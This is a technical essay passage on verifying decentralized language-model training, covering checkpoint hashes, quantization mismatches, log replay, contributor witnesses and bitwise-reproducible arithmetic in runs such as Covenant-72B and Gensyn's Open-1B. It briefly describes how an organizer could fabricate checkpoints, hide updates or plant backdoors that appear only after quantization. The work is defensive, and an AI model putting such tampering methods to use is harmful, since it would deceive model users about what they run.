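CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication. A dishonest organizer is a bigger problem, because it can fabricate the checkpoints after training if all the hashes are published together with the finished model. It could take a model trained in private, mix its weights with random starting weights in gradually changing proportions, and present the mixtures as 6,190 checkpoints. Their hashes would look like those of a real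 run.

Publishing each hash as its round ends makes this much harder and takes little storage. The hashes for all of Covenant-72B's rounds would fill about 198 kilobytes, compared with about 900 terabytes for the checkpoints themselves. An organizer can therefore commit to every checkpoint and store only some. It should commit to the code, data list, starting weights and merging rule before the first round. It may still change its plans, as Covenant AI did when it cut the outer learning rate, but it should publish each change before the round it applies to.

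An organizer that commits to hashes early can still cheat in two ways. First, it could publish several series of hashes under different names and later reveal only the convenient one. To rule this out, it has to announce in advance which log and account it will use, and number the rounds so that any gap or duplicate is visible. Second, it could prepare the entire series in secret and then release the hashes on schedule over three months.

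Real contributors are the best protection against such a prepared series. The weights of round 500 depend on updates that other parties compute from the weights of round 499, so an organizer that does not control those parties can't know the round 500 weights in advance. If the merge gives identical bits on every machine, each contributor can also hash the new shared weights and publish a signature, so that the evidence no longer comes from the organizer alone. One owner with twenty registrations could still produce twenty signatures. But an honest contributor who gets a different hash can report it the same day, and in a later dispute the two sides can compare hashes to find where their records diverge.

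*Atlas* (2025), a framework for recording a model's history, has a useful design for the period after the run. It records each stage in its own Merkle tree and includes the root of that tree in the next stage's tree. Covenant AI could have used such a chain to link its offline chat fine-tuning to the last checkpoint of the public run. The link would commit the organizer to its claim about which checkpoint it started from, but would not establish what it did to that checkpoint afterward.

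### One model, many hashes

Even an honest organizer's release can match none of its published hashes, because a hash identifies a string of bytes and the same model can be stored as many different byte strings.

If a model has a single weight of 0.5, a 32-bit file stores it as 3F000000 in hexadecimal. Two common 16-bit formats, bfloat16 and float16, store it as 3F00 and 3800. The number is the same, but the three files have different hashes. Converting a weight of 0.1 to bfloat16 also changes the number, because the nearest value in that format is 0.10009765625. About 65,000 different 32-bit numbers round to that value, so nobody can work back from the smaller file to the original.

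This matters if contributors hold 32-bit weights during training and the organizer releases a 16-bit file. Organizers often split large models into several files, called shards, and may convert them to another file format. These changes alter the files but not the values of the weights.

| Change | Hash of the file | Hash of each tensor |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting one file into shards | Changes | Stays the same |
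| Moving to another file format | Changes | Stays the same if the format keeps the tensor's bytes |
| Reducing 32-bit weights to 16 bits | Changes | Changes |
| Quantizing to about 4 bits | Changes | Changes |

Hashing each tensor separately, along with its name, shape and number format, therefore solves the problem for shards and often for file formats. The October 2025 version of the OpenSSF software hashes only whole files and parts of files, not individual tensors.

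Quantization, which stores weights in far fewer bits so that a model fits on a smaller computer, causes the most trouble. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for running quantized models at home. By a generous count, the full-precision weights and any calibration data (used to identify which weights matter most) were available for 148 of them, but none recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion.

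Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight quantized files from four repositories with unusually good documentation. Using only the published information, they matched one file exactly. After adding two small missing details, the number format chosen for each tensor and a compiler setting, they matched seven of the eight on a computer with an x86 processor. The compiler setting determines whether the processor calculates $a \cdot b + c$ in one operation, rounding once, or in two, rounding twice. The tiny difference in rounding can lead the quantizer to choose another scale for a whole block of weights, which changes the stored bytes.

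Other differences were outside the weights. A newer version of one converter reproduced all the tensor data but wrote a different file header. The quantizer also records the calibration file's path on the user's disk, so a different folder name can change the output's hash.

### Publishing the conversion

The remedy is to publish the conversion as a deterministic script, one that always gives the same output for the same input, and to hash both sides. For a 16-bit release of a 32-bit checkpoint, the signed record could look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

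| Item | File | SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | round-6190, 32-bit weights | 9f2c…e1 |
| Conversion | convert.py, with software versions and compiler settings | 41d7…08 |
| Output | released model, 16-bit weights | c03a…5b |

A checker compares the input's hash with the one published at the end of round 6,190, runs the script on the input and compares the result with the released file. The organizer must therefore keep the input available, although it is twice the size of the released file.

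In one case, Liu and Tsai reproduced a published 16-bit file exactly from the original developer's checkpoint, on a different machine. With a recent version of the quantization software, switching off the combined calculation gave identical files on the two processor types they tested. This had almost no effect on quality, with perplexity rising from 10.744 to 10.750. But the setting does not remove every difference between processors, so the record still has to include the machine type and software version. The calibration file needs its own hash and has to be available for download. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text, none of its 186 entries matched exactly, and using it changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors.

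Not every user has to repeat the conversion. Liu and Tsai propose that independent parties repeat it and publish signed results in a public log, where no one can remove a report of a mismatch unnoticed.

Somebody should also read the conversion script, since a deterministic script can still add a backdoor. Publishing it before the run ends would stop the organizer from tailoring it to the final weights. Even a script that nobody has tampered with can activate a backdoor. Liu and Tsai point to earlier attacks in which someone prepares a full-precision model so that it misbehaves only after quantization. All the hashes still match, because the harmful change is already in the full-precision weights.

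## Rebuilding the weights from the logged updates

Publishing checkpoint hashes on schedule commits an organizer to specific checkpoints, but it does not show that each checkpoint was produced from the previous one. Log replay tests this. A checker starts from the initial weights and repeats every merge using the recorded updates, recomputing every shared model, including the last.

The checker does not need the training data, the error-feedback buffers or AdamW's running averages. All of these influenced what each contributor sent, but the merge uses only the updates themselves. For every round, the log has to contain:

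- the hash of the shared weights after the merge
- the registration number of each merged contributor, with the hash of its update file and its signature
- the outer learning rate
- the exact version of the merging code, including the rescaling rule and the table that turns 2-bit codes back into numbers

Covenant-72B's training run merged an average of 16.9 updates in each of 6,190 rounds, or about 105,000 update files in total. With a 32-byte hash and a 64-byte signature for each file, the hashes and signatures would fill about 10 megabytes, and the update files themselves would take up most of the storage.

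### A run with a single weight

Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0.500, and three contributors, A, B and C. The rescaling rule shrinks any update larger than the round's median size to that size. The outer learning rate is 1 for the first two rounds and 0.5 after that.

| Round | A | B | C | Average after rescaling | Outer learning rate | Weight by log replay | Weight with a hidden update in round 2 |
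|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 1 | 0.492 | 0.4935 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.5 | 0.490 | 0.4915 |

In round 1 the median is 0.006, so C's update shrinks from 0.012 to 0.006. The average is then 0.005, and the weight falls to 0.495. The other rounds work the same way.

The last column shows what happens if the round 2 merge includes a fourth update of −0.003 that the organizer leaves out of the log. The true average for that round is (0.003 + 0.003 + 0.003 − 0.003) / 4 = 0.0015, so the weight becomes 0.4935, while replaying the log gives 0.492. Round 3 doesn't remove the difference, so the released file ends at 0.4915 and the replay at 0.490.

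With only a hash of the final weights, the checker would learn that the log and the file don't match, but not in which round they first differ. With a hash for every round, the checker can see that the first mismatch is in round 2, and can then restart from the organizer's own round 2 value, 0.4935. Applying the round 3 update to it gives 0.4915, which matches, so the fault is confined to round 2.

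A genuine log can also fail the check if the rule is vague. Lidin and colleagues say that Covenant-72B's rule scales updates relative to their median size. This could mean shrinking only the large updates, as in the example, or bringing every update to the median size. Under the second reading, the average in round 1 would be 0.006 and the weight would fall to 0.494. A checker therefore needs the code, because a one-sentence description is not precise enough.

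### Evidence that recorded gradients are enough

Log replay works only if the recorded updates are enough to keep a copy of a model current. Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues at MIT and Tufts University tested a version of this condition in *Checkmate*. They wanted to protect data-center training against crashes without the slowdown that saving checkpoints normally causes. A network switch copies the merged gradients as they pass between the training machines and sends the copies to a few servers without graphics chips. These servers maintain their own copy of the weights and the optimizer's averages by applying only the optimizer step, without running the model on any data.

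To check the copy, the team trained an image classifier with 60 million weights for 500 steps. In a second run with the same seed, they halted training at every second step and reloaded everything from the servers. The loss followed the same curve as in the uninterrupted run. In a third experiment, they compared the weights and optimizer state after each step, and these matched to eight decimal places.

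This supports the principle, but the test used a model about 1,200 times smaller than Covenant-72B and ran for far fewer steps than a real pretraining run. Bhardwaj and colleagues also had a trusted network and discarded each gradient after use, since they needed only the latest checkpoint. They stress that every gradient must reach the servers exactly once, because a lost or duplicated one makes the copy wrong. A log must likewise contain every update exactly once. Covenant-72B's merge is simpler in one respect, since it subtracts an average and has no optimizer state of its own.

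Comparing hashes requires identical bits, so agreement to eight decimal places is still not enough. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. The merging code should therefore fix both the number format and the order of the additions, for example by registration number.

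If an organizer failed to do this, log replay would still be somewhat useful. Rounding differences only add up in log replay because the updates come from the record, whereas in training a difference changes the next gradient and can grow from there. Rounding once per round in 32-bit arithmetic could shift a weight by roughly 0.04% over 6,190 rounds in the worst case, and usually by much less. A checker could detect large edits, but would have to compare the weights themselves within a tolerance instead of comparing hashes, and could miss edits smaller than that tolerance.

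### What the archive would cost

The following sizes are arithmetic from the settings that Lidin and colleagues published.

| Item | Size |
|---|---|
| One compressed update | 1.99 GB |
| Updates merged in one round, on average | 33.6 GB |
| Merged updates from all 6,190 rounds | 208 TB |
| One full checkpoint with 32-bit weights | 291 GB |
| A 32-bit checkpoint for every round | 1,801 TB |

Calculating the log's size from the estimated 1.1 trillion training tokens instead of the average number of contributors gives 185 terabytes. Either way, the log is much smaller than a full set of checkpoints. Examining the validator's choices as well would require the rejected updates, which bring the total to about 300 terabytes.

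The real files may differ from these estimates. Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds of communication per round, assuming connections of at most 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. At those speeds, uploading 1.99 gigabytes takes 145 seconds, and downloading 33.6 gigabytes takes about nine minutes. Faster connections, smaller files or transfers that overlapped with training could explain the difference. A list of the stored files and their sizes would show whether the estimates are right.

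An archive could also compress the updates more than the run did. The run used 12 bits to record each value's position, while the theoretical minimum is about 7.36. Lidin and colleagues found that an encoding close to the minimum took too much time during training, but time matters less in an archive. At the minimum, the 208 terabytes would shrink to about 139, and anyone could still restore the original files exactly and check their hashes.

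Storage prices depend on the provider and on how quickly the data must be available. Storing 208 terabytes costs about $2,080 a month, or $25,000 a year, for each cent charged per gigabyte per month. Bhardwaj and colleagues value 1.7 million hours on graphics chips at $15 million in cloud prices, or about $9 an hour. At that rate, the roughly 279,000 chip-hours of merged work in Covenant-72B would come to some $2.5 million, and a year of storage at one cent would add about one percent. The comparison is rough because the hourly price comes from a different run on different chips.

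Replay needs little computing power. In the Checkmate tests, one 28-core server took about half a second to apply an AdamW step to a model with 6.7 billion weights. At that rate, one merge for Covenant-72B might take five or six seconds, and 6,190 merges might take nine or ten hours. Unpacking the updates would add time, and the weights would need more memory than one of those servers has. Even so, the whole replay would probably take days on a few ordinary servers, whereas the training took three months on well over a hundred B200 chips.

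The download is harder for an individual, since 208 terabytes take 38 days at 500 megabits per second. Different people can check different stretches of the run if the organizer also keeps a full checkpoint for every hundredth round, which adds 18 terabytes. A stretch of 100 rounds, including its first checkpoint, is about 3.7 terabytes and takes about 16 hours to download. The checker starts from that checkpoint, replays the stretch and compares the hash of the result with the one published for the end of the stretch. Together, these checks cover the whole run if each stretch starts from exactly the weights the previous one ended with.

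### Contributors as witnesses

A team in a data center could publish the same kind of log, but outsiders would have to trust that it lists the updates the team merged. In a decentralized run, contributors hold their own copies of the shared model in every round, so they can contradict a false log.

In the example with one weight, suppose that A, B and C merged only their own three updates in round 2, so each held 0.492. If the organizer then published the hash of 0.4935, all three could object at once. But if the validator had told them to merge the fourth update as well, all three would hold 0.4935, and their hashes would match the organizer's. The log would then be false because it omitted the fourth update, and replaying it would expose the omission. The contributors' hashes and log replay detect different false claims, so a checker needs both.

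The witnesses that Sigstore planned for its log would similarly check that the log has only grown. Such witnesses also make sure that everyone who looks at a log sees the same list, as transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* explains. Without them, an organizer could show contributors one log during the run and outsiders a different one afterwards. Contributors can do more than check that a log has only grown, because they can calculate what the next hash should be.

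When a contributor and the organizer publish different hashes, outsiders can find out who is right by taking the last checkpoint both sides agree on, downloading the 33.6 gigabytes of updates for the disputed round and repeating one merge. If the two sides disagree about which updates belonged to that round, outsiders can check the signed file hashes and the validator's published selection.

No contributor has to stay for the whole run, but each round needs at least one who is independent of the organizer and willing to publish. With an average of 16.9 merged contributors, this requirement seems modest, though registration numbers alone can't show that it is met. Contributors may also skip the computation and sign whatever hash the organizer has posted. To prevent this, each contributor could first publish a hash of its result combined with a secret random number. It would reveal the result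 and the number only after all the others had published their hashes, so a contributor that had not computed the weights would have nothing to copy.

Each witness has to hash 291 gigabytes per round, which is practical if the software builds a Merkle tree on the GPUs. A single pass of SHA-256 on an ordinary CPU could take half the round.

### How Psyche uses commitments and witnesses

Psyche, the network on which the AI company Nous Research trained the Consilience model, has witnesses built into its protocol. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes a coordinator that runs as a smart contract (a program stored and executed on a blockchain) on Solana. The coordinator keeps the list of participants, moves the run from one phase to the next, and supplies the random numbers that determine who trains on which data and who acts as a witness.

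In each step, a participant computes a compressed update, stores it as a file and sends the others a ticket with the file's hash. They use the ticket to fetch the file from one another. The hash also makes the ticket a commitment to the update.

The witnesses then use Bloom filters to report which updates they received. A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. To record an update, the witness applies several hash functions to it, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check whether an update is in the filter, someone computes the same positions. If any of those bits is still 0, the update is certainly not in the filter. If all are 1, it probably is, though other updates may have set those bits by chance.

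If too few witnesses confirm a step, the run enters a cooldown phase, in which some participants save a checkpoint. Training then pauses until new participants join, according to *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*, a post by LambdaClass, a company that works on Psyche.

This design keeps a run going when machines fail, but provides less than log replay requires. Nobody can recover the list of updates from a Bloom filter, and its occasional false positives make it weak evidence in a dispute. Nous Research accepts these errors for efficiency and mentions a Merkle tree as the more definitive alternative. The tickets would make a good index for an archive, but participants send them to each other in messages, so somebody would have to save them. The witness reports describe the updates but do not include a hash of the resulting model.

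Hashing the model would be difficult in Psyche anyway. Nous Research says that the weights vary slightly between machines because participants never average uncompressed data. The differences are too small to matter for training, but they could still lead honest participants to publish conflicting hashes. Such a run would need either a check that tolerates small differences or a single reference copy that everyone adopts at regular intervals. Psyche saves a checkpoint after each epoch (500 steps, for example), and these checkpoints could serve as reference copies. Even participants already in the run would then have to load them or compare their own weights with them.

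Psyche's participants begin each training step before applying the previous step's updates, so they compute each update from slightly outdated weights. Repeating the training would require reproducing this delay, but replaying the log does not, because it only involves applying the finished updates in the recorded order.

### Who keeps the old updates

Covenant-72B's contributors kept their updates in their own storage buckets on Cloudflare R2, a cloud service, so the archive was spread over at least 70 registrations from the start. A contributor whose updates were merged in every round would have accumulated 12.3 terabytes. Anyone who controls a bucket can empty it, and the training process gives contributors little reason to keep old files.

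Newcomers need each update for only a short time. If the leading validator's checkpoint is a few rounds old, a newcomer can catch up by downloading the updates merged since then and applying them in order, which is log replay on a small scale. After nine rounds, or a little over three hours, those updates take up more space than a fresh 32-bit checkpoint, so downloading the checkpoint takes less data. In Psyche, newcomers do not need old updates because they download the current model from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, or collect its layers from other participants.

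Someone therefore has to preserve the older updates for verification. A single missing file stops the replay. A checker can resume from the next full checkpoint, but the missing update could have contained anything that fits the difference between the weights before and after the gap. An organizer could hide a change by deleting the update file from the round in which it was made.

If the log contains the hash of every file, the holders of the archive do not have to be trustworthy, because they can't replace a file unnoticed, although they can still delete one. Spreading three copies of Covenant-72B's 208 terabytes evenly over 70 participants would take about 9 terabytes each. But contributors may leave halfway through the run, so it is probably better for the organizer and at least one outside institution to each copy every update as soon as the validator selects it.

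Organizers also move on, as Covenant AI did when it left Bittensor. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research announced that it was following its 40-billion-weight run on a test network with several new models trained in parallel. Doubts about a model may arise years after its release, so whoever pays for the archive should commit to a retention period before the run begins.

### A complete log of dishonest updates

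Suppose the organizer in the example records the fourth update of −0.003 in the log, under a registration number of its own. The replay now gives 0.4935 after round 2 and 0.4915 after round 3. Every hash matches, and A, B and C confirm the hashes. The log is complete and correct, although the organizer may have made up the value −0.003.

An organizer that controlled every registration could choose the final weights first and then write a series of updates that leads to them from the declared starting point. Log replay would confirm each step. Independent contributors rule out fabricating the whole series this way, but they can't tell from another party's file whether it came from training on the assigned text, training on poisoned documents, or no training at all.

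With signed entries, an investigator at least knows which registration submitted a suspicious update and in which round. To find out whether A's 0.003 in round 1 came from honest training, someone has to repeat A's training. Nous Research describes finding a practical way to verify such work as an open problem.

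## Making a training step replayable bit for bit

In a step replay, a checker takes the weights that contributor A started from, along with A's text, code and random seed, and repeats the training step. Suppose A sent an update of 0.003 and the checker gets 0.0030000002. The hashes of these two numbers look unrelated, so A appears to have cheated, although A may have run the step correctly on a different type of chip. Comparing hashes works only if every honest repetition produces the same bits, and ordinary training software does not guarantee this.

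### Why the same recipe gives different weights

As in merging, rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of its terms. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, give an example with the numbers 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. Converted from bits to decimals, the results are:

| Order of addition | Sum in 32 bits | Rounded to 16 bits |
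|---|---|---|
| (10.02 + 13.1628…) + 0.2 | 23.3828144 | 23.390625 |
| (10.02 + 0.2) + 13.1628… | 23.3828125 | 23.375 |

The 32-bit sums differ by only about 0.000002. But the smaller sum, 23.3828125, is exactly halfway between two neighbouring 16-bit numbers, and the standard rule for ties rounds it down here. The slightly larger sum rounds up. The difference is now about 0.016, 8,192 times as large, and it carries into the next operation.

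A matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, consists of many sums with thousands of terms each. A graphics chip splits the work among thousands of threads. Chips with different numbers of computing units split it differently, and differences in memory speed can also change the order of the additions.

Rounding can differ even when the order is the same. One cause is the combined multiply-and-add instruction that changed some of the quantized files Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild. With three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 is 0.0001 if the chip rounds only at the end, but 0 if it first rounds the product to 1.02. Averages can also differ, because an ordinary processor divides by the number of items, while NVIDIA's software multiplies by a rounded reciprocal. With three digits, 2 / 3 is 0.667 but 2 × 0.333 is 0.666. Donaghy and colleagues note that the two methods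 can disagree whenever the divisor is not a power of two, so a rule for merging 17 updates has to specify which one to use.

Chips also differ in how they handle numbers extremely close to zero. Below about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, 32-bit numbers lose precision and take longer to process. Apple's graphics chips replace them with zero, while ordinary processors and NVIDIA chips keep them by default.

The same seed can produce different random numbers on different kinds of chip, because each kind has its own generator. Srivastava and colleagues found differences even among NVIDIA chips. Five types produced identical lists of up to 40,960 random numbers from one seed, but as the lists grew longer, one type after another began to deviate.

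Training on several machines adds two more causes. Standard data loaders hand out documents in an order that depends on the number of machines. Standard communication software adds up the machines' gradients in an order that depends on the number of machines and the method it selects for the network.

### Repeatable on one machine, different on another

Training software often has a "deterministic mode", which makes a computation give the same result every time on the same machine with the same software. Bitwise reproducibility is stronger because it requires the same bits on different hardware. If a contributor relies only on deterministic mode, a checker with another type of chip would still get a different hash from the contributor's.

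Srivastava and colleagues demonstrated this on three types of NVIDIA chip, with the same software version, the same seed and deterministic settings switched on. Runs on the same type of chip matched exactly, but the three types produced different models. The differences were small. Changing the chip moved the weights by 1.1 on a standard distance measure, while changing the order of the training data moved them by 133.2.

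A checker might therefore accept any result that is close enough, but hardware differences grow over many steps, so a tolerance loose enough to pass every honest contributor may also pass a dishonest one. Srivastava and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers forged training records that passed such checks. A tolerance is particularly risky against backdoors, because a few hundred documents can be enough to create one.

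### Recording how values were rounded

Srivastava and colleagues propose that the trainer calculate with more digits than the model needs and round the result after each layer. In their experiments, the trainer used 64-bit arithmetic and rounded to 32 bits. Results from different chips first differ in the last few digits, so rounding usually removes the differences.

Rounding fails to make two chips' results match when the results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. Suppose both parties round to two decimal places. The trainer's chip computes 0.12499, which rounds to 0.12, while the checker's computes 0.12501, which would round to 0.13. The trainer therefore records "down" in a log, and the checker follows the log and also rounds to 0.12.

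Following the log for every value would create new errors. If the trainer gets 0.12001 and the checker gets 0.11999, both would round to 0.12, but a recorded "down" would make the checker round to 0.11. The trainer therefore records a direction only for values near a rounding boundary and writes "ignore" for all others. How near a value must be depends on the type of layer, because the results of layers that add up more terms differ more between chips.

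The team tested the method by training an image classifier with 23 million weights from scratch and fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, on Shakespeare. For every pairing of three NVIDIA chip types, the checker reproduced the trainer's weights exactly. Without the log, the models still diverged despite the use of 64-bit arithmetic and rounding.

Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as the baseline, and checking took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. For GPT-2, a step took 8 seconds in the baseline, 11 for the trainer and 13.5 for the checker. The timing table describes the baseline only as training without rounding or disk writes. If the baseline already used 64-bit arithmetic, the slowdown relative to normal training would be larger.

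The size of the log is a bigger obstacle. Each entry has three possible values, and the software packs five entries into a byte. After further compression, the GPT-2 log took up 18 to 20 megabytes per step. The checker had to correct only about 21 roundings per step out of some 92 million entries, but the trainer cannot tell in advance which entries a checker with a different chip will need.

The GPT-2 steps processed 512 tokens each, while one local step in Covenant-72B processed 393,216. If Covenant-72B needed only as many log entries per token as GPT-2, a contributor's log would be about 14 gigabytes per local step, or some 415 gigabytes per round, compared with 2 gigabytes for the compressed update. The real log would be larger because a model with 72 billion weights performs far more calculations per token.

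The log also gives a dishonest trainer some control over the resulting model. If the trainer knows which chip the checker will use, it can find the values where the checker will follow the log and choose which way to round each one. With *n* such values, it can choose among up to $2^n$ models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this is not enough to insert a backdoor of the trainer's choice, because all these models still come from the declared data and settings. They leave a full analysis and training on several machines to future work.

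### Fixing the order of every operation

The other solution is to make every chip do the same arithmetic in the same order, so there are no differences to correct. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) describes RepOps, a library of reproducible operations that the company Gensyn developed for settling disputes about training results.

Multiplying two matrices *A* and *B* shows how the library can fix the order without doing everything one step at a time. Each entry of the result *C* is a sum:

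$$C_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} A_{ik} B_{kj}$$

The entries of a matrix product don't depend on each other, so a chip can compute them in any order or many at once. Only the additions within each entry follow a fixed order, from *k* = 1 to *K*. A result with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns still has almost 17 million separate sums that the chip can distribute among its threads.

RepOps removes the other differences by making all chips follow one convention, generally the behavior of the least capable chip it supports. It always rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition. It replaces extremely small numbers with zero on every chip, because Apple's chips do so. Its random-number generator computes the number at position *i* directly from the seed and *i*, so the result does not depend on how many threads share the work.

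In 2025, the library worked only with 32-bit numbers and one graphics chip at a time. For large matrices, Arun and colleagues found that it took about 35% longer than NVIDIA's optimized software on one chip and 60 to 70% longer on another. The slowdown was greater for small matrices because they leave fewer sums to compute in parallel. Training a Llama model with about a billion weights took 67% longer on an A100, a data-center chip, and 374% longer on the smaller T4.

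Arun and colleagues list advantages of RepOps over rounding logs, including having nothing extra to store or send. They also point out that rounding logs fail if a difference between chips reaches beyond the extra digits. However, they mistakenly attribute the 18-megabyte log to a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights. The tested version had 117 million, so the log was much larger relative to the model than they imply.

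### How Gensyn trained Open-1B

Gensyn's Open-1B, released in September 2026, extended this approach to a complete training run on many chips. Donaghy and colleagues trained the model on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, using six machines, or nodes, with eight NVIDIA H100 chips each. The text came from four public collections of web pages, code and scientific writing. Two thirds of it came from DCLM-baseline, which Covenant AI also declared.

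They first made the order of the text independent of the cluster. One random-number generator selects the collection that supplies the next document, and others shuffle the files within each collection and the documents within each file. All start from values fixed for the run. The software joins the selected documents into one stream and cuts it into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens, enough for 4,096 next-token predictions.

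The software divides the windows among the chips only after that. With *R* chips, chip *r* gets window *m* if dividing *m* by *R* leaves the remainder *r*. For example, chip 5 gets windows 5, 53, 101 and so on if there are 48 chips, and windows 5, 29, 53 and so on if there are 24. Each training step uses the same windows however many chips there are, so a single computer can reconstruct the exact text that the cluster used in any step.

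Adding up the gradients also needed a fixed order. During most of the run, each step consisted of 288 small batches, six per chip, and the software combined their gradients in three stages:

- Each chip adds the gradients of its six batches.
- Within a node, the eight chips exchange pieces of their totals without doing any arithmetic. Each chip then adds up the pieces assigned to it, always from chip 0 to chip 7.
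- The six nodes, numbered 0 to 5, combine their results in pairs, as ((0 + 1) + (2 + 3)) + (4 + 5).

NVIDIA's standard communication software would have given almost the same sums. Donaghy and colleagues found that its result within a node differed from a single machine's by roughly one part in 100 billion, which is still enough to change a hash.

Unlike the data order, the gradient sums depend on the cluster's layout. Someone who repeats a step must group the gradients as the original cluster did, so the training record should include the layout.

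After every step, the software hashed each chip's training data and its portions of the gradients, weights and optimizer averages. Gensyn also released a checkpoint for every hundredth step. At the precision used in the run, the weights and optimizer averages take up about 16 gigabytes per checkpoint and about 13 terabytes across the whole run.

Several other choices make the run easier to repeat. It used no dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of the network in each step. The learning rate and batch size changed automatically at predetermined token counts. The software skipped five steps whenever the gradient became abnormally large, which happened twice. The code contains all these rules, so a checker does not need a separate record of decisions made during the run, as with Covenant-72B. The starting weights come from the reproducible random-number generator with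 the seed 42. Programmers often choose this number, so a secret search for a convenient seed is unlikely, but the organizer still knew the seed when it prepared the data.

### Replaying one step

To repeat a step, one computer does the work of all 48 chips in sequence:

1. It loads the training state from just before the step and finds the right position in the data stream.
2. It computes and adds the gradients of chip 0's six batches.
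3. It does the same for chips 1 to 7, adding each total in turn, and averages the result for the first node.
4. It repeats this for the other five nodes and combines the six results in the same pairs as the cluster did.
5. It applies the AdamW update, hashes the new state and compares the hash with the published one.

The computer can merge each pair of results as soon as both are ready and store unfinished pairs on disk, so it does not have to keep 48 gradients in memory. Gensyn's audit tool supports NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, as well as common types of CPU.

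Step replay makes it less important when the hashes were published. An organizer could invent the entire series after training, but anyone who replayed an invented step would discover the deception.

Donaghy and colleagues do not report how long a replay takes. Their single-node speed measurements work out to about 5,300 tokens per second per H100. At that rate, a typical step of 4.7 million tokens would take about 15 minutes on one H100, and the larger steps near the end of training would take half an hour. A home computer would usually need longer.

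During the run, technical problems forced the team to restart from a saved checkpoint several times, and they compared the hashes of the repeated steps with the earlier hashes. Because both attempts ran on the same kind of cluster, these comparisons mainly test determinism. A published list of steps that outsiders had repeated on other hardware would be better evidence of reproducibility.

### Checking a step between two saved checkpoints

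Donaghy and colleagues say anyone can use their tool to check any step. But to replay step 150, a checker needs the training state after step 149, and Gensyn saved complete states only every hundred steps. The paper does not explain where the tool gets the missing state.

One option is to replay all 50 steps from the checkpoint at step 100 to step 150. These early steps have only 3.1 million tokens each, so replaying one would take about 10 minutes on one H100, and replaying all 50 would take a little over eight hours. In the main part of the run, where each step has 4.7 million tokens, reaching a step just before the next checkpoint would take about 25 hours.

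The other option is to get the state after step 149 from someone who has already computed it. The checker hashes this 16-gigabyte state and compares the hash with the published one, so the supplier does not have to be trustworthy, as with archived updates. The checker then replays only step 150. Storing the states for all 80,957 steps would take about 1.3 petabytes, a hundred times as much as the saved checkpoints.

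A successful check of step 150 shows only that the published state after step 149 leads to the published state after step 150. If the organizer tampered with step 120, the replay of step 150 would still succeed because it starts from the altered weights. Donaghy and colleagues write that the whole run produces a single hash that proves the model was trained exactly as declared. The hash proves this only once people have checked the starting weights and every step. The team wants to divide that work among many volunteers.

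### What reproducibility cost

Open-1B took 29.5 days, of which 27.8 were spent training. Donaghy and colleagues compared their software with an optimized PyTorch version of the same model. The first four columns give their measurements, and the last two give ratios calculated from those measurements.

| Nodes | PyTorch, tokens per second | RepOps without hashing | RepOps with hashing | Slowdown without hashing | Slowdown with hashing |
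|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288,000 | 42,100 | 40,000 | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 534,000 | 82,700 | 74,900 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 923,000 | 159,700 | 132,700 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| 6 | 1,136,000 | 217,500 | 169,400 | 5.2 | 6.7 |

The team puts the slowdown at about a factor of five, but that figure is for six nodes and excludes the hashing that the audit depends on. With hashing, the factor is 6.7. At the PyTorch version's speed, the same cluster could have processed all 400 billion tokens in about four days.

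A slow network also helps keep the factor down to five. As the number of nodes grows, PyTorch spends more of its time waiting for data, so RepOps's extra computing time matters less. A contributor in a decentralized run communicates only once per round, so the single-node factor is more relevant.

Hashing takes about 6 seconds per step, or 21% of the time on six nodes. The software first copies the data from the graphics chips to the ordinary processors. Hashing directly on the graphics chips, as Gan and Ghodsi did, should save most of this time, and Donaghy and colleagues plan to switch.

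The slowdown would have been worse without the 8-bit integers the team used for most of the model's multiplications. Integers don't need rounding, so the chip can add them in any order and get the same result. With the usual 16-bit numbers, RepOps was 12.2 times slower than PyTorch on one node. That is much worse than the 67% slowdown Arun and colleagues measured in 2025, probably because they compared RepOps with 32-bit training, which is slower than 16-bit training.

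Using 8-bit numbers made training less stable. In an early attempt, the gradients in the first part of the network grew out of control after about 2,000 steps. The problem came from the scale used to convert weights to integers, which the model learned during training. The usual remedy, rounding up or down at random, would have required another reproducible source of random numbers. The team instead recalculated the scale from the weights at every step, which added about 2% to the step time.

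The lower precision probably also made the model slightly worse. Open-1B finished training with a loss about 0.2 higher (a perplexity about 22% higher) than the 16-bit PyTorch version trained on the same text in the same order.

Open-1B is clearly weaker than OLMo 2 1B, an openly documented model of similar size. It averaged 25.4 points on ten benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B before its final training stage. But OLMo 2 1B had seen 4 trillion tokens, ten times as many as Open-1B. The gap is therefore mainly a result of stopping Open-1B's training early, which the team did because its software was slow and its budget was limited. It can't be used to measure how much reproducible arithmetic harms a model.

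### What Open-1B leaves to trust

Donaghy and colleagues released the training code and the audit tool, but they call the RepOps library "proprietary". Checkers therefore depend on a library controlled by the organizer they are checking. A dishonest organizer could make the library apply the same hidden change during training and the audit, or report a match without doing the calculation.

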